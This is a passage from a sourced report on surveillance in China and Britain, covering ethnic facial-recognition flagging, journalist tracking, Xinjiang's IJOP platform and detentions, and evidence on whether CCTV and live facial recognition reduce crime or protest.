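When a system flags people by their facial features instead of checking a list, they have no entry to ask the police to remove, and they cannot change their face to avoid being flagged. Publicity abroad affected the companies. Alibaba, whose cloud business had offered a similar function, said it had removed ethnic labels from its products, and the French footballer Antoine Griezmann ended his sponsorship deal with Huawei. But people in Sanmenxia had no inquiry like Thornton's, and outsiders cannot tell whether the police there stopped flagging people this way.

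### Journalists, foreign students and their contacts

Authorities can also start with a category of people and compile a list of individuals in it. In July 2021 the authorities in Henan invited bids for a system that would compile files on journalists, foreign students and other people they considered suspicious. Reuters reported the plan in *Chinese province targets journalists, foreign students with planned new surveillance system* (2021). The plan called for 3,000 facial recognition cameras connected to national and regional databases. The technology company Neusoft won the 5 million renminbi contract.

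Officials using the system would mark each journalist red, yellow or green, in descending order of risk. If a journalist marked red or yellow booked a ticket to Henan, the system would send an alert before they arrived. It would also grade foreign students as excellent, ordinary, or "key people and unstable personnel", using information such as attendance, exam results and nationality. Reuters could not establish whether the system ever went into operation.

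More recent evidence shows that a contractor did build something similar elsewhere, at least as a demonstration. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) describes a platform designed for police in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing that hosted events at the 2022 Winter Olympics. A cybersecurity researcher who uses the name NetAskari found it online without adequate protection. A tab for journalist files contained records of almost every foreign journalist based in Beijing around 2021, with passport photographs, private phone numbers and visa details.

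The system tagged some journalists as "trackable" so that it could warn police when one entered the area. It could show which train carriage and seat a person had arrived in, and it collected photographs from the ticket gates at ski resorts. NetAskari found records of the movements of acquaintances who had recently skied there.

It also drew graphs of who knew whom, based on how often cameras captured people together. Somebody who met a foreign reporter several times could appear in the system without any officer choosing them. Police could then phone them and warn them off. The records in the demonstration were real, and someone with access to official data must have supplied them, but the demonstration does not prove that officers in Zhangjiakou used every function.

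The reporter might learn of such a call only when a source stopped answering messages. NetAskari, who had worked as a journalist in China, found his own file on the platform only because somebody had left it exposed.

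## Xinjiang: cameras and mass detention

Outsiders know more about how police use surveillance data in Xinjiang than anywhere else in China, because researchers and journalists have obtained a police app and several sets of internal documents. From 2017 the authorities there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to pick people for investigation and sent many of them to camps. Cameras supplied some of the data, but more of the information that led to detention probably came from officials who visited homes and searched phones.

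### The region and the campaign from 2014

Xinjiang, in China's far north-west, covers a sixth of the country's territory and has about 26 million people. About 45 per cent are Uyghurs and 42 per cent are Han, China's majority group, up from 7 per cent Han in 1953. Most of the rest belong to other largely Muslim peoples, such as the Kazakhs and Hui. Riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people in July 2009. In March 2014 attackers with knives killed 31 people at Kunming railway station, far outside the region, and in May a bombing at an Urumqi market killed dozens more.

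That month the government launched its "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism, which it linked to religious extremism and separatism. Local officials circulated lists of signs of extremism. The UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) found that the signs included growing a big beard, suddenly giving up drinking and smoking, and refusing to watch television. The campaign became much harsher after Chen Quanguo moved from Tibet in 2016 to become Xinjiang's Party secretary. He brought the "convenience police station", a small post on a street corner, from Tibet. Xinjiang had 7,629 of them by mid-2018.

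### What Human Rights Watch could see in the app

Police and other officials use a phone app to send information to the IJOP and receive tasks from it. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse-engineered a November 2017 copy of the app. The researchers recreated many of its screens and read the code behind others. They had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they saw the forms but no real records, and could not examine how the central system worked. The app is therefore good evidence of what its designers wanted officials to do, but not of how often officials did it.

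Human Rights Watch at first wrongly reported that the app used Face++, a Megvii product, to compare faces with identity photographs. After Megvii objected, the organisation confirmed that the Face++ code was in the log-in function and did not work. The app did have a function for comparing faces, but it did not come from Megvii.

### From a petrol station to an officer's phone

The IJOP links information to each resident's identity card number. Some of this information comes automatically from street cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters and parcel deliveries. Devices called wifi sniffers record the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. Some checkpoints have "data doors" that also collect identifiers from phones, although the people walking through know only that their card or face is being checked.

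Officials enter much of the rest by hand, during home visits, street stops and phone inspections. They record a person's height, blood type, relatives, bank account and religious status, and whether the person uses any of 51 listed internet tools, including WhatsApp.

The authorities also collected DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65, and voice samples from passport applicants. Police can link these to the same identity number. Elsewhere in China, police have taken DNA from people unconnected to any crime, but Human Rights Watch knew of no other region that had compelled its whole population to give such samples.

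Much of the system seems to have worked by simple "if a, then b" rules. Suppose a man borrows his sister's car and stops for petrol. A camera at the entrance reads the number plate, and he must swipe his identity card before filling the tank. The system detects that he is not the registered owner and sends an officer a task. The officer finds out why he had the car, picks a reason from a menu, and reports whether the case needs further investigation.

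Other tasks concerned people who had moved house, stayed abroad "too long" or used an unusual amount of electricity. In electricity cases, the officer received the meter reading and could choose explanations such as "renovation" or "farmer". The app scored officials, and supervisors could check how many tasks each had completed. The campaign also targeted officials the authorities considered disloyal, so an officer had good reason to treat a doubtful case as suspicious.

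The app also had a menu of 36 "person types" for officials to apply to the people they questioned. Some had an obvious connection with security, such as the relatives of people who had blown themselves up. Others included people who:

- had gone on pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission
- had collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm"
- had stopped using a smartphone
- seldom used their front door or talked to their neighbours
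- had more children than the law allowed
- lived in a home for which visiting officials had not recorded an electricity meter number

A resident could fall into the last category because an official had forgotten to fill in a box.

If someone on the system's list reached a checkpoint, the app could send officers instructions to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them at once. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved about freely for a week after police released him from a detention centre, but then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Police told him they updated the list every day and that he should stay away from public places.

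### One week in June 2017

The "China Cables", internal documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, include figures on what happened to people the system flagged. Zhu Hailun, then the region's top security official, had several of the documents sent to local leaders with handwritten orders, including the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017). From 19 to 25 June 2017, the IJOP gave officials in southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the camps, and put 706 in criminal detention. They placed another 2,096 under preventive surveillance and were "temporarily unable" to detain 5,508. These figures do not account for the remaining 419 people.

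Officials had detained 67 per cent of the people on the list by the end of the week. Including those they could not yet detain brings the share to 90 per cent, which is presumably why The Irish Times' *China Cables* reported that the authorities considered almost everyone flagged worthy of detention. The results differed greatly between the four prefectures.

| Prefecture | People flagged | Criminal detention | Sent to camps | Share sent to camps |
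|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | None listed | 11,165 | 68% |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 542 | 2,475 | 75% |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 79 | 1,306 | 55% |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 85 | 737 | 28% |

The prefecture figures add up to 200 more than the stated total, so at least one figure is wrong, but the error is too small to explain these differences. The system may have flagged different kinds of people in each place, or some prefectures may have had more room in their camps. But the figures also suggest that local officials had considerable freedom in deciding what to do with each person it flagged.

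The names were often unreliable. Some people had moved away, some had phones registered to somebody else, and some were dead, with other people still using their documents. Officials also found civil servants and university students "difficult to handle". The command responded by calling people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and telling officials to search harder for them.

### What part the cameras played

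The figures for that week do not separate video flags from other flags, so outsiders cannot calculate the cameras' share. Two other bulletins from the same month cover people the authorities found entirely through records. The command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) covers 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. Its *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) covers 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account at least three times.

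Few of the 36 person types depended on cameras. A camera at a petrol station could help detect a borrowed car, but officials usually learned about somebody's children, passport or donations to a mosque from files, neighbours or the person's own answers. OHCHR also cites leaked police records of community informants.

From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit residents regularly. In December 2017 they sent more than a million to spend a week in mainly rural homes, and from early 2018 the visitors stayed at least five days every two months. ChinaFile's *China's Government Has Ordered a Million Citizens to Occupy Uighur Homes* (2018) describes village children who recognise the outsiders at once and shout "I love China". A woman whose husband was in a camp told OHCHR that her visitors were present even while she helped her children with their homework.

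Phone searches could lead to detention. A woman living abroad told Human Rights Watch that officials in Xinjiang, where her husband often travelled back, had found WhatsApp on his phone. He explained that the app had come with the phone, and she sent him the receipt they asked for, but the authorities took him to a camp soon afterwards.

Cameras seem to have been more useful for finding and confining people whom the authorities already suspected. Checkpoints could recognise a listed person by identity card or phone, and by face even if the person had left both at home. In the summer of 2019, Vera Zhou, a Hui student at the University of Washington, put her card on the scanner at a mall in Xinjiang and looked into the camera. An alarm sounded and guards pulled her aside, according to ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020). Outside her police precinct,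 she normally pretended to be a wealthy Han student who had forgotten her card and could not be bothered with face scans.

Her method depended on guards letting through people who looked Han. OHCHR likewise cites reports that officers systematically checked members of ethnic minorities while other travellers used "green channels". Police in Sanmenxia used software to look for Uyghur faces, but most of the behaviour listed in the app had nothing to do with ethnicity or religion. Officers could still apply the app's rules mainly to Uyghurs by choosing whom to stop and whose homes to visit.

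### The UN assessment and China's reply

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) published its assessment of Xinjiang on 31 August 2022. Its staff had studied Chinese laws, official statistics, satellite images and leaked documents, and interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in facilities in Xinjiang. They concluded that China had arbitrarily detained people on a large scale, at least from 2017 to 2019, and that this might constitute crimes against humanity. They also found a consistent pattern of invasive electronic surveillance directed at Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups.

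The office did not endorse an estimate of how many people were detained. ChinaFile's *Public Security Minister's Speech Describes Xi Jinping's Direction of Mass Detentions* (2022) argues that a leaked speech from June 2018 makes estimates of one to two million more plausible. Local police files also support a very high figure. They appear to show that more than 12 per cent of ethnic minority adults in Konasheher, a county in Kashgar prefecture, were in some form of detention in 2018.

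China says the measures were lawful and necessary to fight terrorism. The Chinese government told the UN committee on racial discrimination that it had lawfully set up the centres to provide vocational training and remove the conditions in which extremism spreads. Officials said trainees could leave whenever they liked and that all had "graduated" by December 2019. China's reply to the 2022 assessment was 131 pages long and included a detailed chronology of extremist activity, according to Macau Daily Times' *Human rights*.

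The attacks were real, and a government has to respond to them. China reports that Xinjiang has had no terrorist incidents since 2016, but large numbers of people began entering the camps only in April 2017. By the government's own account, then, the attacks had stopped before mass detention began. The camps may have prevented further attacks, although Xinjiang also had many more police and checkpoints by that time.

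The claim that the centres were lawful and voluntary is weaker. The regional rules that authorised them date from October 2018, a year and a half after the mass referrals began. In its white paper, the government describes the centres as residential and says that courts or security officials decided who went there. None of the former detainees OHCHR interviewed had been able to visit home or had seen a lawyer.

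### Evidence since the camps

Even if the camps have closed, many people are probably still in prison. Xinjiang's courts sentenced 86,655 people to five years or more in 2017, over ten times as many as in 2016. Anyone given a ten-year term then would normally still be serving it in 2026. Satellite images showed prisons and detention centres expanding after 2019. SBS News' *Satellite imagery reveals 'one of the largest detention campaigns since WWII'* (2026) describes how the camps have changed. Such images can show walls and new buildings, but not how many people are inside.

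There is much less independent evidence about checkpoints in 2025 and 2026. When Dake Kang of AP returned in 2021, most of the razor wire around public buildings and many of the cameras in Kashgar were gone, but people were still afraid. The authorities may still monitor residents as closely as before, because they already have their biometric data and can keep tracking their phones and cards.

The best recent evidence on equipment is Kondi's procurement study, *Monitoring the Frontier* (2026). Kondi found the same surveillance architecture in Xinjiang as in Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and supply networks designed to stay ahead of foreign sanctions and export controls. Tatlow and Feng report that these procurement records include official phrases such as "Eliminate Unseen Threats".

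### What Xinjiang can show about the rest of China

Human Rights Watch considers Xinjiang's systems particularly intrusive but similar in basic design to those that police are planning and building across China. Local governments elsewhere also use grid staff, link records to identity numbers and send alerts about listed people. The campaign was also not purely a local policy. ChinaFile reads the minister's 2018 speech as evidence that Xi Jinping knew about the campaign and supported both it and continued spending on detention facilities.

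Police elsewhere may use similar equipment differently. Kondi chose four regions where surveillance had affected people especially severely, so the results may not apply to an ordinary province. The IJOP may also have covered only Xinjiang. When someone's phone or card disappeared from the system, an officer could report that the person had left the region. Human Rights Watch reasoned that a system connected to its counterparts in other provinces would already have had this information.

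Other provinces could buy the same cameras and software far more easily than they could reproduce the home visits, checkpoints and camps. Police elsewhere also detain people after alerts, but these are usually fugitives or others the police have individually listed. The clearest warning from Xinjiang is that officials collected details as ordinary as meter readings and car ownership, and residents had no formal way to see or correct them. China has since passed a data protection law, but it gives state bodies broad exemptions.

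## Effects on crime

Cameras may deter people from offending, help police identify offenders, or displace offences to places without cameras. For example, a thief who notices a camera in a pharmacy might leave a customer's purse alone, take it anyway and give the police a usable picture of their face, or go and steal a purse at a bus stop without cameras instead.

A camera system can produce many arrests without preventing any offences, so the arrests that police often cite are not proof that cameras cut crime. British research suggests that cameras modestly deter crime, mostly property crime, and help more with detection. China has published impressive claims but very little information for testing them.

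### Why a fall in crime needs a comparison

Suppose a council installs cameras in a town centre, and recorded crime there falls from 1,000 offences a year to 900. In a similar town centre with no new cameras, it falls from 2,000 to 1,800. Crime has fallen by 10 per cent in both, so the cameras probably made no difference.

Researchers often express the comparison as a relative effect size, (*a* × *d*) / (*b* × *c*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of offences before and after in the area with cameras, and *c* and *d* are those in the comparison area. In this example the result is (1,000 × 1,800) / (900 × 2,000), or 1. A result above 1 means crime fell further, or rose less, in the area with cameras.

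Even with a good comparison area, estimates of the cameras' effect can be wrong. Councils tend to install cameras after a year of unusually high crime, and crime often falls from a peak even without cameras. Cameras can also raise recorded crime, because operators report fights that nobody else would have reported to the police.

### The Home Office evaluation of 2005

The Home Office paid for hundreds of camera schemes before it had good evidence that they worked. It then commissioned an evaluation of 14 systems, which Gill and Spriggs (2005) describe in *Assessing the impact of CCTV*. They had police figures for 13 systems and usually compared the year before installation with the year after. They left out offences that street cameras could hardly affect, such as thefts inside homes. Seven projects had a suitable comparison area, and for most of the others they used the surrounding police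 division instead.

Crime fell in six of the 13 areas and rose in seven. Only two systems did significantly better than their comparison areas, and one of those results was doubtful. In the area called City Outskirts, crime fell by 28 per cent, but it had risen sharply in the year before installation and was already falling across the division. The council had also improved the street lighting.

The other success was Hawkeye, a system covering 58 car parks, where vehicle crime fell by 73 per cent. Across the remaining systems, the average relative effect size was 1.02, plus or minus 0.14. Martin Gill told the BBC that the results would be "disappointing" for supporters of cameras, according to Statewatch's *UK*. But given the margin of error, there could still have been a real reduction of around 10 per cent, so the evaluation rules out large effects better than small ones.

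Nearly all the conditions favoured Hawkeye, a car-park camera scheme. Its cameras covered 95 to 100 per cent of the ground, signs at the entrances announced them, and most of the car parks had few ways in or out. Its pictures helped the police catch several prolific thieves, and their detection rate rose from 9 to 17 per cent. Crime fell by 80 per cent in the car parks with the worst records. In the low-risk ones, it fell from 49 offences to 31, which could have been due to chance.

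Gill and Spriggs found that impulsive offences, especially those involving alcohol, were less likely than planned ones to fall after cameras were installed. Somebody who throws a punch outside a pub usually hasn't thought about the camera, whereas a car thief has time to consider the risk of getting caught.

### Forty years of studies

The most important review of the research, *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019), combined 76 evaluations, 34 of them British. Each compared crime before and after installation in an area with cameras and an area without. The average relative effect size was 1.14, which the College of Policing's summary for British police, *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*, gives as a 13 per cent reduction in crime. *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) uses a different method to convert the same result to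 10.1 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval, about 7 to 18 per cent, is wider than the gap between these two estimates.

The average also combines very different results. The percentages below are the College of Policing's.

| Setting, offence or type of scheme | Evaluations | Crime compared with areas without cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Car parks | 8 | 37% lower |
| Residential areas | 16 | 12% lower |
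| Town and city centres | 33 | No significant difference |
| Drug offences | 6 | 20% lower |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 14% lower |
| Property crime | 22 | 14% lower |
| Violent crime | 29 | No significant difference |
| Cameras with several other measures | 14 | 34% lower |
| Cameras alone | 36 | No significant difference |

In town and city centres, where British councils put many of their cameras, seven studies reported a fall in crime and three reported a rise. The weak result for violence also matters because ministers and councils often cited violent crimes, such as the killing of James Bulger, to justify cameras.

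Crime was 15 per cent lower where somebody watched the cameras live and could send help, but systems that only recorded had no significant effect. The difference may be partly because councils that employ operators also take crime prevention seriously in other ways.

Gaffney and colleagues put the average reduction in crime in the British studies at 18 per cent, well above the overall figure. Better lighting, fences and guards, rather than the cameras themselves, may explain much of this difference. Twelve of the 14 schemes that combined cameras with several other measures were British, as were six of the eight schemes in car parks.

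The 18 per cent figure also does not apply to most of Britain's cameras. Thirty of the 34 British evaluations covered systems with live monitoring, and the other four did not specify whether monitoring was live. No British study in the review tested the kind of camera found above a shop counter, which records to a machine that staff rarely look at. Councils that kept their cameras after 2010 but stopped paying people to watch them may have lost most of the preventive benefit.

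Assessors disagree about the quality of the review by Piza and colleagues. The College of Policing calls its evidence on crime reduction strong. Gaffney and colleagues rate its methods "low", mainly because it did not assess the risk of bias in each evaluation, but still consider it the best evidence available. They also note that the results vary far more between schemes than chance would explain. The average is a poor guide to what cameras will do on any particular street. Piza and colleagues recommend aiming cameras at vehicle and property crime, and not using them as a "stand-alone" measure.

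Later work has not changed these findings much. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American research centre, lists a 2020 review by the same team, also of 76 studies, which found the largest reductions in schemes run by security personnel. Its studies end in 2018, when British police had barely begun to use live facial recognition (LFR). These reviews therefore provide evidence on whether watched cameras deter car thieves, but none on whether LFR watchlists deter anyone.

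### Displacement

Cameras displace crime to neighbouring areas less often than critics expected. Displacement matters because a fall in crime near the cameras does little for the town as a whole if the crime only moves elsewhere. Piza and colleagues had 50 studies with figures for neighbouring areas, and only six showed displacement. In 15, crime fell in the neighbouring area as well, possibly because offenders may not know exactly where the coverage stops. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits.

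Gill and Spriggs found displacement in three camera systems. Crime in general moved into the area around one system, burglary moved into the area around another, and vehicle crime moved into gaps between the cameras in the third. Like other evaluators, they looked mainly at nearby streets, so they would miss a thief who went to another town or switched from stealing purses to online fraud.

### How often footage helps to solve a crime

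Far fewer researchers have studied whether CCTV helps police solve crimes than whether it prevents them. The best British evidence comes from the railways, where British Transport Police supervisors must record at the end of each investigation whether CCTV was useful and, if not, why. *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool* (Ashby, 2017) analysed these records for 251,195 crimes between 2011 and 2015.

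Investigators had footage in 45 per cent of all cases and found it useful in 29 per cent. In another 29 per cent no camera covered the place, and in 20 per cent officers had not asked for the recording. Technical problems were less common, with faulty systems accounting for 2.4 per cent of cases, overwritten recordings for 2.9 per cent and poor pictures for 4.9 per cent. The police could therefore gain more by asking for existing footage than by installing sharper cameras, although officers sometimes have good reason not to ask, such as when a suspect has confessed.

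Detection rates were much higher when police had useful footage. They solved 55.7 per cent of robberies with it and 8.9 per cent without it. For theft from the person, the rate was about 2 per cent without useful footage and 25 percentage points higher with it. The difference was smaller for shoplifting, at ten points, probably because many shops call the police only after staff have caught somebody. There was no significant difference for drug and weapon offences, because an officer who finds drugs or a weapon in a search already has the suspect.

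These gaps do not measure how many crimes the cameras solved. Supervisors judged the footage after they knew whether the investigation had succeeded, and some may have been more likely to call it useful if the case was solved. Officers were also more likely to have footage for serious crimes, which they presumably put more effort into anyway. Ashby says a study of this kind cannot establish causation. But the difference for robbery is so large that these biases are unlikely to explain all of it.

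Railways also have unusually good coverage. British Transport Police can view about 30,000 station cameras from one control centre. Even on the railway, footage was much scarcer beside the tracks than in stations. The share of crimes with useful footage is probably lower on an ordinary high street, where an officer has to ask each shop for its recording. The kind of offence matters outside Britain as well. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *How do police use CCTV footage in criminal investigations?* reports the most positive results for assaults.

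Cameras seem to do least to prevent violence, but they can help a good deal in investigating it. A drunk attacker may ignore a camera, but the police can still use the footage later.

### The Croydon pilot

Live facial recognition (LFR) mostly helps police find people they can already name, because those are the people on its watchlists. This comes later than working out who committed a crime, which Ashby's investigators often needed to do. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 LFR arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. Over 1,000 of the more than 1,400 people arrested through the technology by then had been charged or cautioned.

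More than 470,000 people walked past the Metropolitan Police's fixed cameras in Croydon between October 2025 and March 2026, and officers made 173 arrests, or one for every 2,700 people. According to the force, crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than in the same six months a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls were 21 per cent lower.

The arrests are good evidence that police can find people using the cameras. One woman had been at large for more than 20 years after failing to appear in court over an assault in 2004, and the police might well never have found her without them. Officers also arrested a man wanted for a rape in Croydon that November. Thirty-seven of the 173 arrests were for breaches of court conditions.

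The Met's announcement does not break down the rest by offence, but Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026) gives some detail for the first three months. A third of those arrests were for violence against women and girls, and others were for burglary, carrying an offensive weapon and recall to prison. Of 249 people arrested through LFR in Croydon since the start of 2024, 193 had been charged or cautioned. Some of the other 56 may still have been under investigation, and a person recalled to prison does not need a new charge, so Inside Croydon goes too far in saying that the cameras had "not identified a criminal" in those cases.

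The fall in crime is much weaker evidence. The Met gave no figures for a comparison area, so its announcement does not show whether crime fell by the same amount in other London town centres. Police vans with LFR had also been visiting Croydon's high street for two years before the pilot, and most of the 146 arrests not made with the fixed cameras presumably came from those visits. The Met was therefore comparing six months of fixed cameras with six months in which LFR vans were already visiting.

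The cameras were also off nearly all the time. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests represent about 100 hours of operation, a little over 2 per cent of the six months. The cameras could still have deterred people while off, since a thief cannot tell whether a camera on a lamp post is running. The arrests may also have kept some active offenders off the street. But every operation also brought specialist officers and neighbourhood police to the high street, and more police in a crime hotspot could reduce crime without any cameras.

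It is unclear which offences the Met counted. Much violence against women happens at home, where a camera on the high street can have only an indirect effect. Arresting a violent partner could prevent further offences, but a change in how many victims went to the police could also affect the figures. Inside Croydon reported early figures for Fairfield ward, where crime was down 12 per cent after three months, but the final announcement refers only to "the area".

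In January 2026 the Met promised an evaluation in the coming months, and it released the results in a press statement on 13 May. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) was more cautious than the Met, reporting that the fall in crime had "coincided" with the pilot. No independent evaluation seems to have followed. In November the Home Office repeated the 10.5 per cent figure while announcing new legislation, again without a comparison.

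A proper test would not be difficult, because the police already hold monthly crime figures for every ward. An outside researcher could compare several years of figures for central Croydon, the surrounding wards, and similar town centres where LFR has never been used. The Met could also choose comparison streets before it switches on the West End cameras, which are due in December.

London as a whole had 97 murders in 2025, its lowest rate per head on record, and the Met commissioner, Mark Rowley, gave facial recognition some of the credit, Biometric Update reported. He also credited detective work and action against organised crime. Many things could have lowered the murder rate, so it can't show what the cameras contributed.

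Timandra Harkness, writing in UnHerd (2026), doubts that LFR will prevent crime. She argues that offenders would think crime is riskier only after a great many arrests, followed by court appearances and real penalties, and that police and courts lack the resources for this. Repeated stops might merely persuade some offenders to go somewhere with less surveillance. This prediction is reasonable, but it has no more data behind it than the Met's claim does.

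### No matches in Norwich

Croydon's arrest rate may not carry over to other places. Police in Norwich, a smaller city in the east of England, first used LFR there in November 2026. They scanned more than 7,000 passers-by and found no matches, according to Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026).

At Croydon's rate, officers would have expected two or three arrests from 7,000 people, and would have made none in about one of every 13 such operations. The Met's 2026 log shows about six alerts per 10,000 faces. At that rate, they would have expected about four alerts, and would have had none in only about one of every 65 operations. Chance could explain the Norwich result, but the city probably had either fewer wanted people on its streets or a watchlist that suited it less well. The cameras may also have missed someone.

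One operation cannot show whether crime fell, but this one suggests that a van's value depends heavily on where the police park it. That matters now that the Home Office is paying for dozens more. The Met chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot where earlier deployments had gone well. In a force with no such place, officers may work for a day without result.

### Chinese claims and Chinese statistics

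There seems to be no well-known evaluation of Skynet or Sharp Eyes with matched comparison areas, and the College of Policing does not list China among the countries in Piza and colleagues' review. Chinese local governments installed cameras in different years and at different densities, and procurement notices record many of the dates, so a researcher could compare counties that bought early with similar ones that bought late. But that would require regular, detailed crime figures for each county, which China does not publish. Chinese criminologists have studied cameras and street crime within single cities, often unnamed, using police records of arrested offenders, which leave out those the police never caught.

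In 2022 China's Ministry of Public Security said that recorded robberies and snatch thefts had fallen by 96 per cent between 2012 and 2021, and thefts by about 63 per cent. If cameras caused a quarter of that fall, their effect across the whole country was about as large as the average British scheme's effect in its own area.

However, other changes in those years could also explain some of the fall in street crime. Chinese shoppers switched from cash to phone payments, which left robbers with much less to steal. Recorded fraud roughly tripled between 2012 and 2020 as criminals moved online. Cameras may have encouraged some of them to move, in which case part of the fall in street crime is displacement to online fraud, which studies of neighbouring streets would not detect.

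Chinese crime figures also need to be read with caution. Police count a crime only when they formally open a case, and they have often had targets for the share of cases they solve. An officer can improve that share by not opening a case that looks unsolvable. Many minor thefts and assaults count as "public security" violations and go into separate statistics. Definitions also change, and recorded crime fell by about a third in 1992 largely because the authorities had raised the value above which a theft counted as a crime.

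British police have also fudged crime figures, and in 2014 the statistics regulator withdrew its quality mark from police-recorded crime in England and Wales. But England and Wales have a large annual survey of people's experiences as victims of crime, including crimes they never reported to the police. China publishes no regular national equivalent, so outsiders cannot check whether a fall in recorded theft means fewer thefts.

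Claims about individual arrests are easier to believe. In April 2018, police in Nanchang used facial recognition to find a wanted man in a crowd of about 60,000 at a concert by the pop star Jacky Cheung, and officers elsewhere made further arrests at his shows. Like the Croydon arrests, these cases show that the technology can find fugitives, but not how many it misses or whether crime fell.

Chinese officials often cite missing children to justify surveillance. In 2016 China's Ministry of Public Security launched an alert system called Tuanyuan, or "Reunion", which sends a missing child's photograph and details to phone users near the place of disappearance. Officials later reported that about 98 per cent of the children in the alerts had been found. Many had run away or got lost, though, and most such children turn up in any country, so the rate might have been nearly as high without the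 system.

Police success in solving decades-old abductions is more impressive, but street cameras had little to do with it. The ministry said that in 2021 police found more than 10,000 people who had gone missing or been abducted as children in earlier years, and they relied heavily on DNA. A database of faces helped police identify Mao Yin, who disappeared in Xi'an in 1988 when he was two, without needing the country's hundreds of millions of cameras. In 2020 they reportedly aged his childhood photograph by computer, compared the result with the national database and confirmed his identity with a DNA test.

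### The attacks of 2024

On 11 November 2024 a 62-year-old man drove a car into people exercising at a sports centre in Zhuhai, China, and killed 35 of them. Five days later a former student stabbed eight people to death at a vocational college in Wuxi. The BBC counted 19 attacks on strangers in China that year, which killed 63 people, up from 16 deaths in 2023.

Police detained the attackers in Zhuhai and Wuxi at once, so better cameras could not have helped to identify them. Surveillance failed to deter or predict the attacks. The Zhuhai driver was angry about his divorce settlement, according to the police, and wounded himself with a knife after the attack. An attacker who does not expect to escape has little reason to fear cameras, and street cameras cannot detect a grievance about a divorce. Nothing suggests that either man was on a police list of key persons, so an alert for listed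 people would probably not have helped.

The attacks are strong evidence that China's network does not let the police anticipate violence in general, but weak evidence about robbery or car theft, where offenders usually want to get away. Nobody can count the attacks that police may have prevented, and official secrecy adds to the difficulty. In Zhuhai, the authorities took almost a day to announce the death toll, while censors removed videos and workers cleared away flowers left at the scene. The minister responded by ordering more AI, although in both cases there was no warning sign that a camera could have recorded.

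Britain's cameras have also recorded attackers without preventing the attack. On 7 July 2005, they filmed four men with rucksacks entering Luton station on their way to bomb London's transport system. The men killed 52 people, and the footage later helped detectives reconstruct the attack.

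## Effects on protest and everyday behaviour

Cameras can affect a protest in three ways. Police may use them to stop it, by spotting the crowd early or picking out organisers on their way there. They may let it go ahead and use the footage to identify participants afterwards. Or people may stay at home because they expect the police to identify them. Avoiding a lawful activity because someone may be watching is called a chilling effect. It is clear that police in both countries have identified people afterwards, but it is much harder to show that cameras have stopped protests or kept people away.

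### Police purchases and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues (2023) examined whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest. They compared 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with about 28,000 contracts that public security bodies had signed with facial recognition companies. The data on unrest came from GDELT, a database that uses software to classify events in news reports.

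Police bought more software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and the counties around it) was one standard deviation higher, purchases were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how much a figure typically varies. But unrest and police purchases could both have risen for another reason, such as rapid economic growth. The economists therefore ran a second analysis using only the unrest that local weather could predict, since a thunderstorm may affect whether people gather but gives the police no direct reason to buy software. An algorithm chose the best predictors from 18 weather measurements, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The effect estimated this way was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

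It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make even an effective system look useless. The economists instead compared how different places responded to similar weather. Suppose workers in two cities are angry about unpaid wages, and both cities have the kind of weather in which people tend to protest. If facial recognition suppresses protest, unrest should rise less in the city whose police have more of it. Leaving out the controls, the model is:

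unrest = *b*₁ × AI + *b*₂ × weather + *b*₃ × (AI × weather)

Here "AI" is the number of facial recognition contracts the police have accumulated, and "weather" is how favourable conditions are to unrest. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average. In the basic version, *b*₂ was 0.92 and *b*₃ was −0.23. A one-unit rise in "weather" therefore raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations where AI was average, and by 0.69, a quarter less, where AI was one standard deviation higher. The effect of "weather" fell by more than half where police had bought more AI and more high-resolution cameras together, but cameras without the software did not change it.

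In average weather, one standard deviation more AI was associated with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, so these results do not mean that facial recognition cuts unrest by a quarter. The technology seems to have mattered mainly when conditions already favoured a protest.

The study's main weakness is that police chose how much facial recognition to buy. Forces that bought a lot may also have recruited more informers, who could have kept protests small without any software. Beraja and colleagues found that purchases by bodies outside public security, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect, and that allowing for police hiring hardly changed the result, but neither check accounts for informers.

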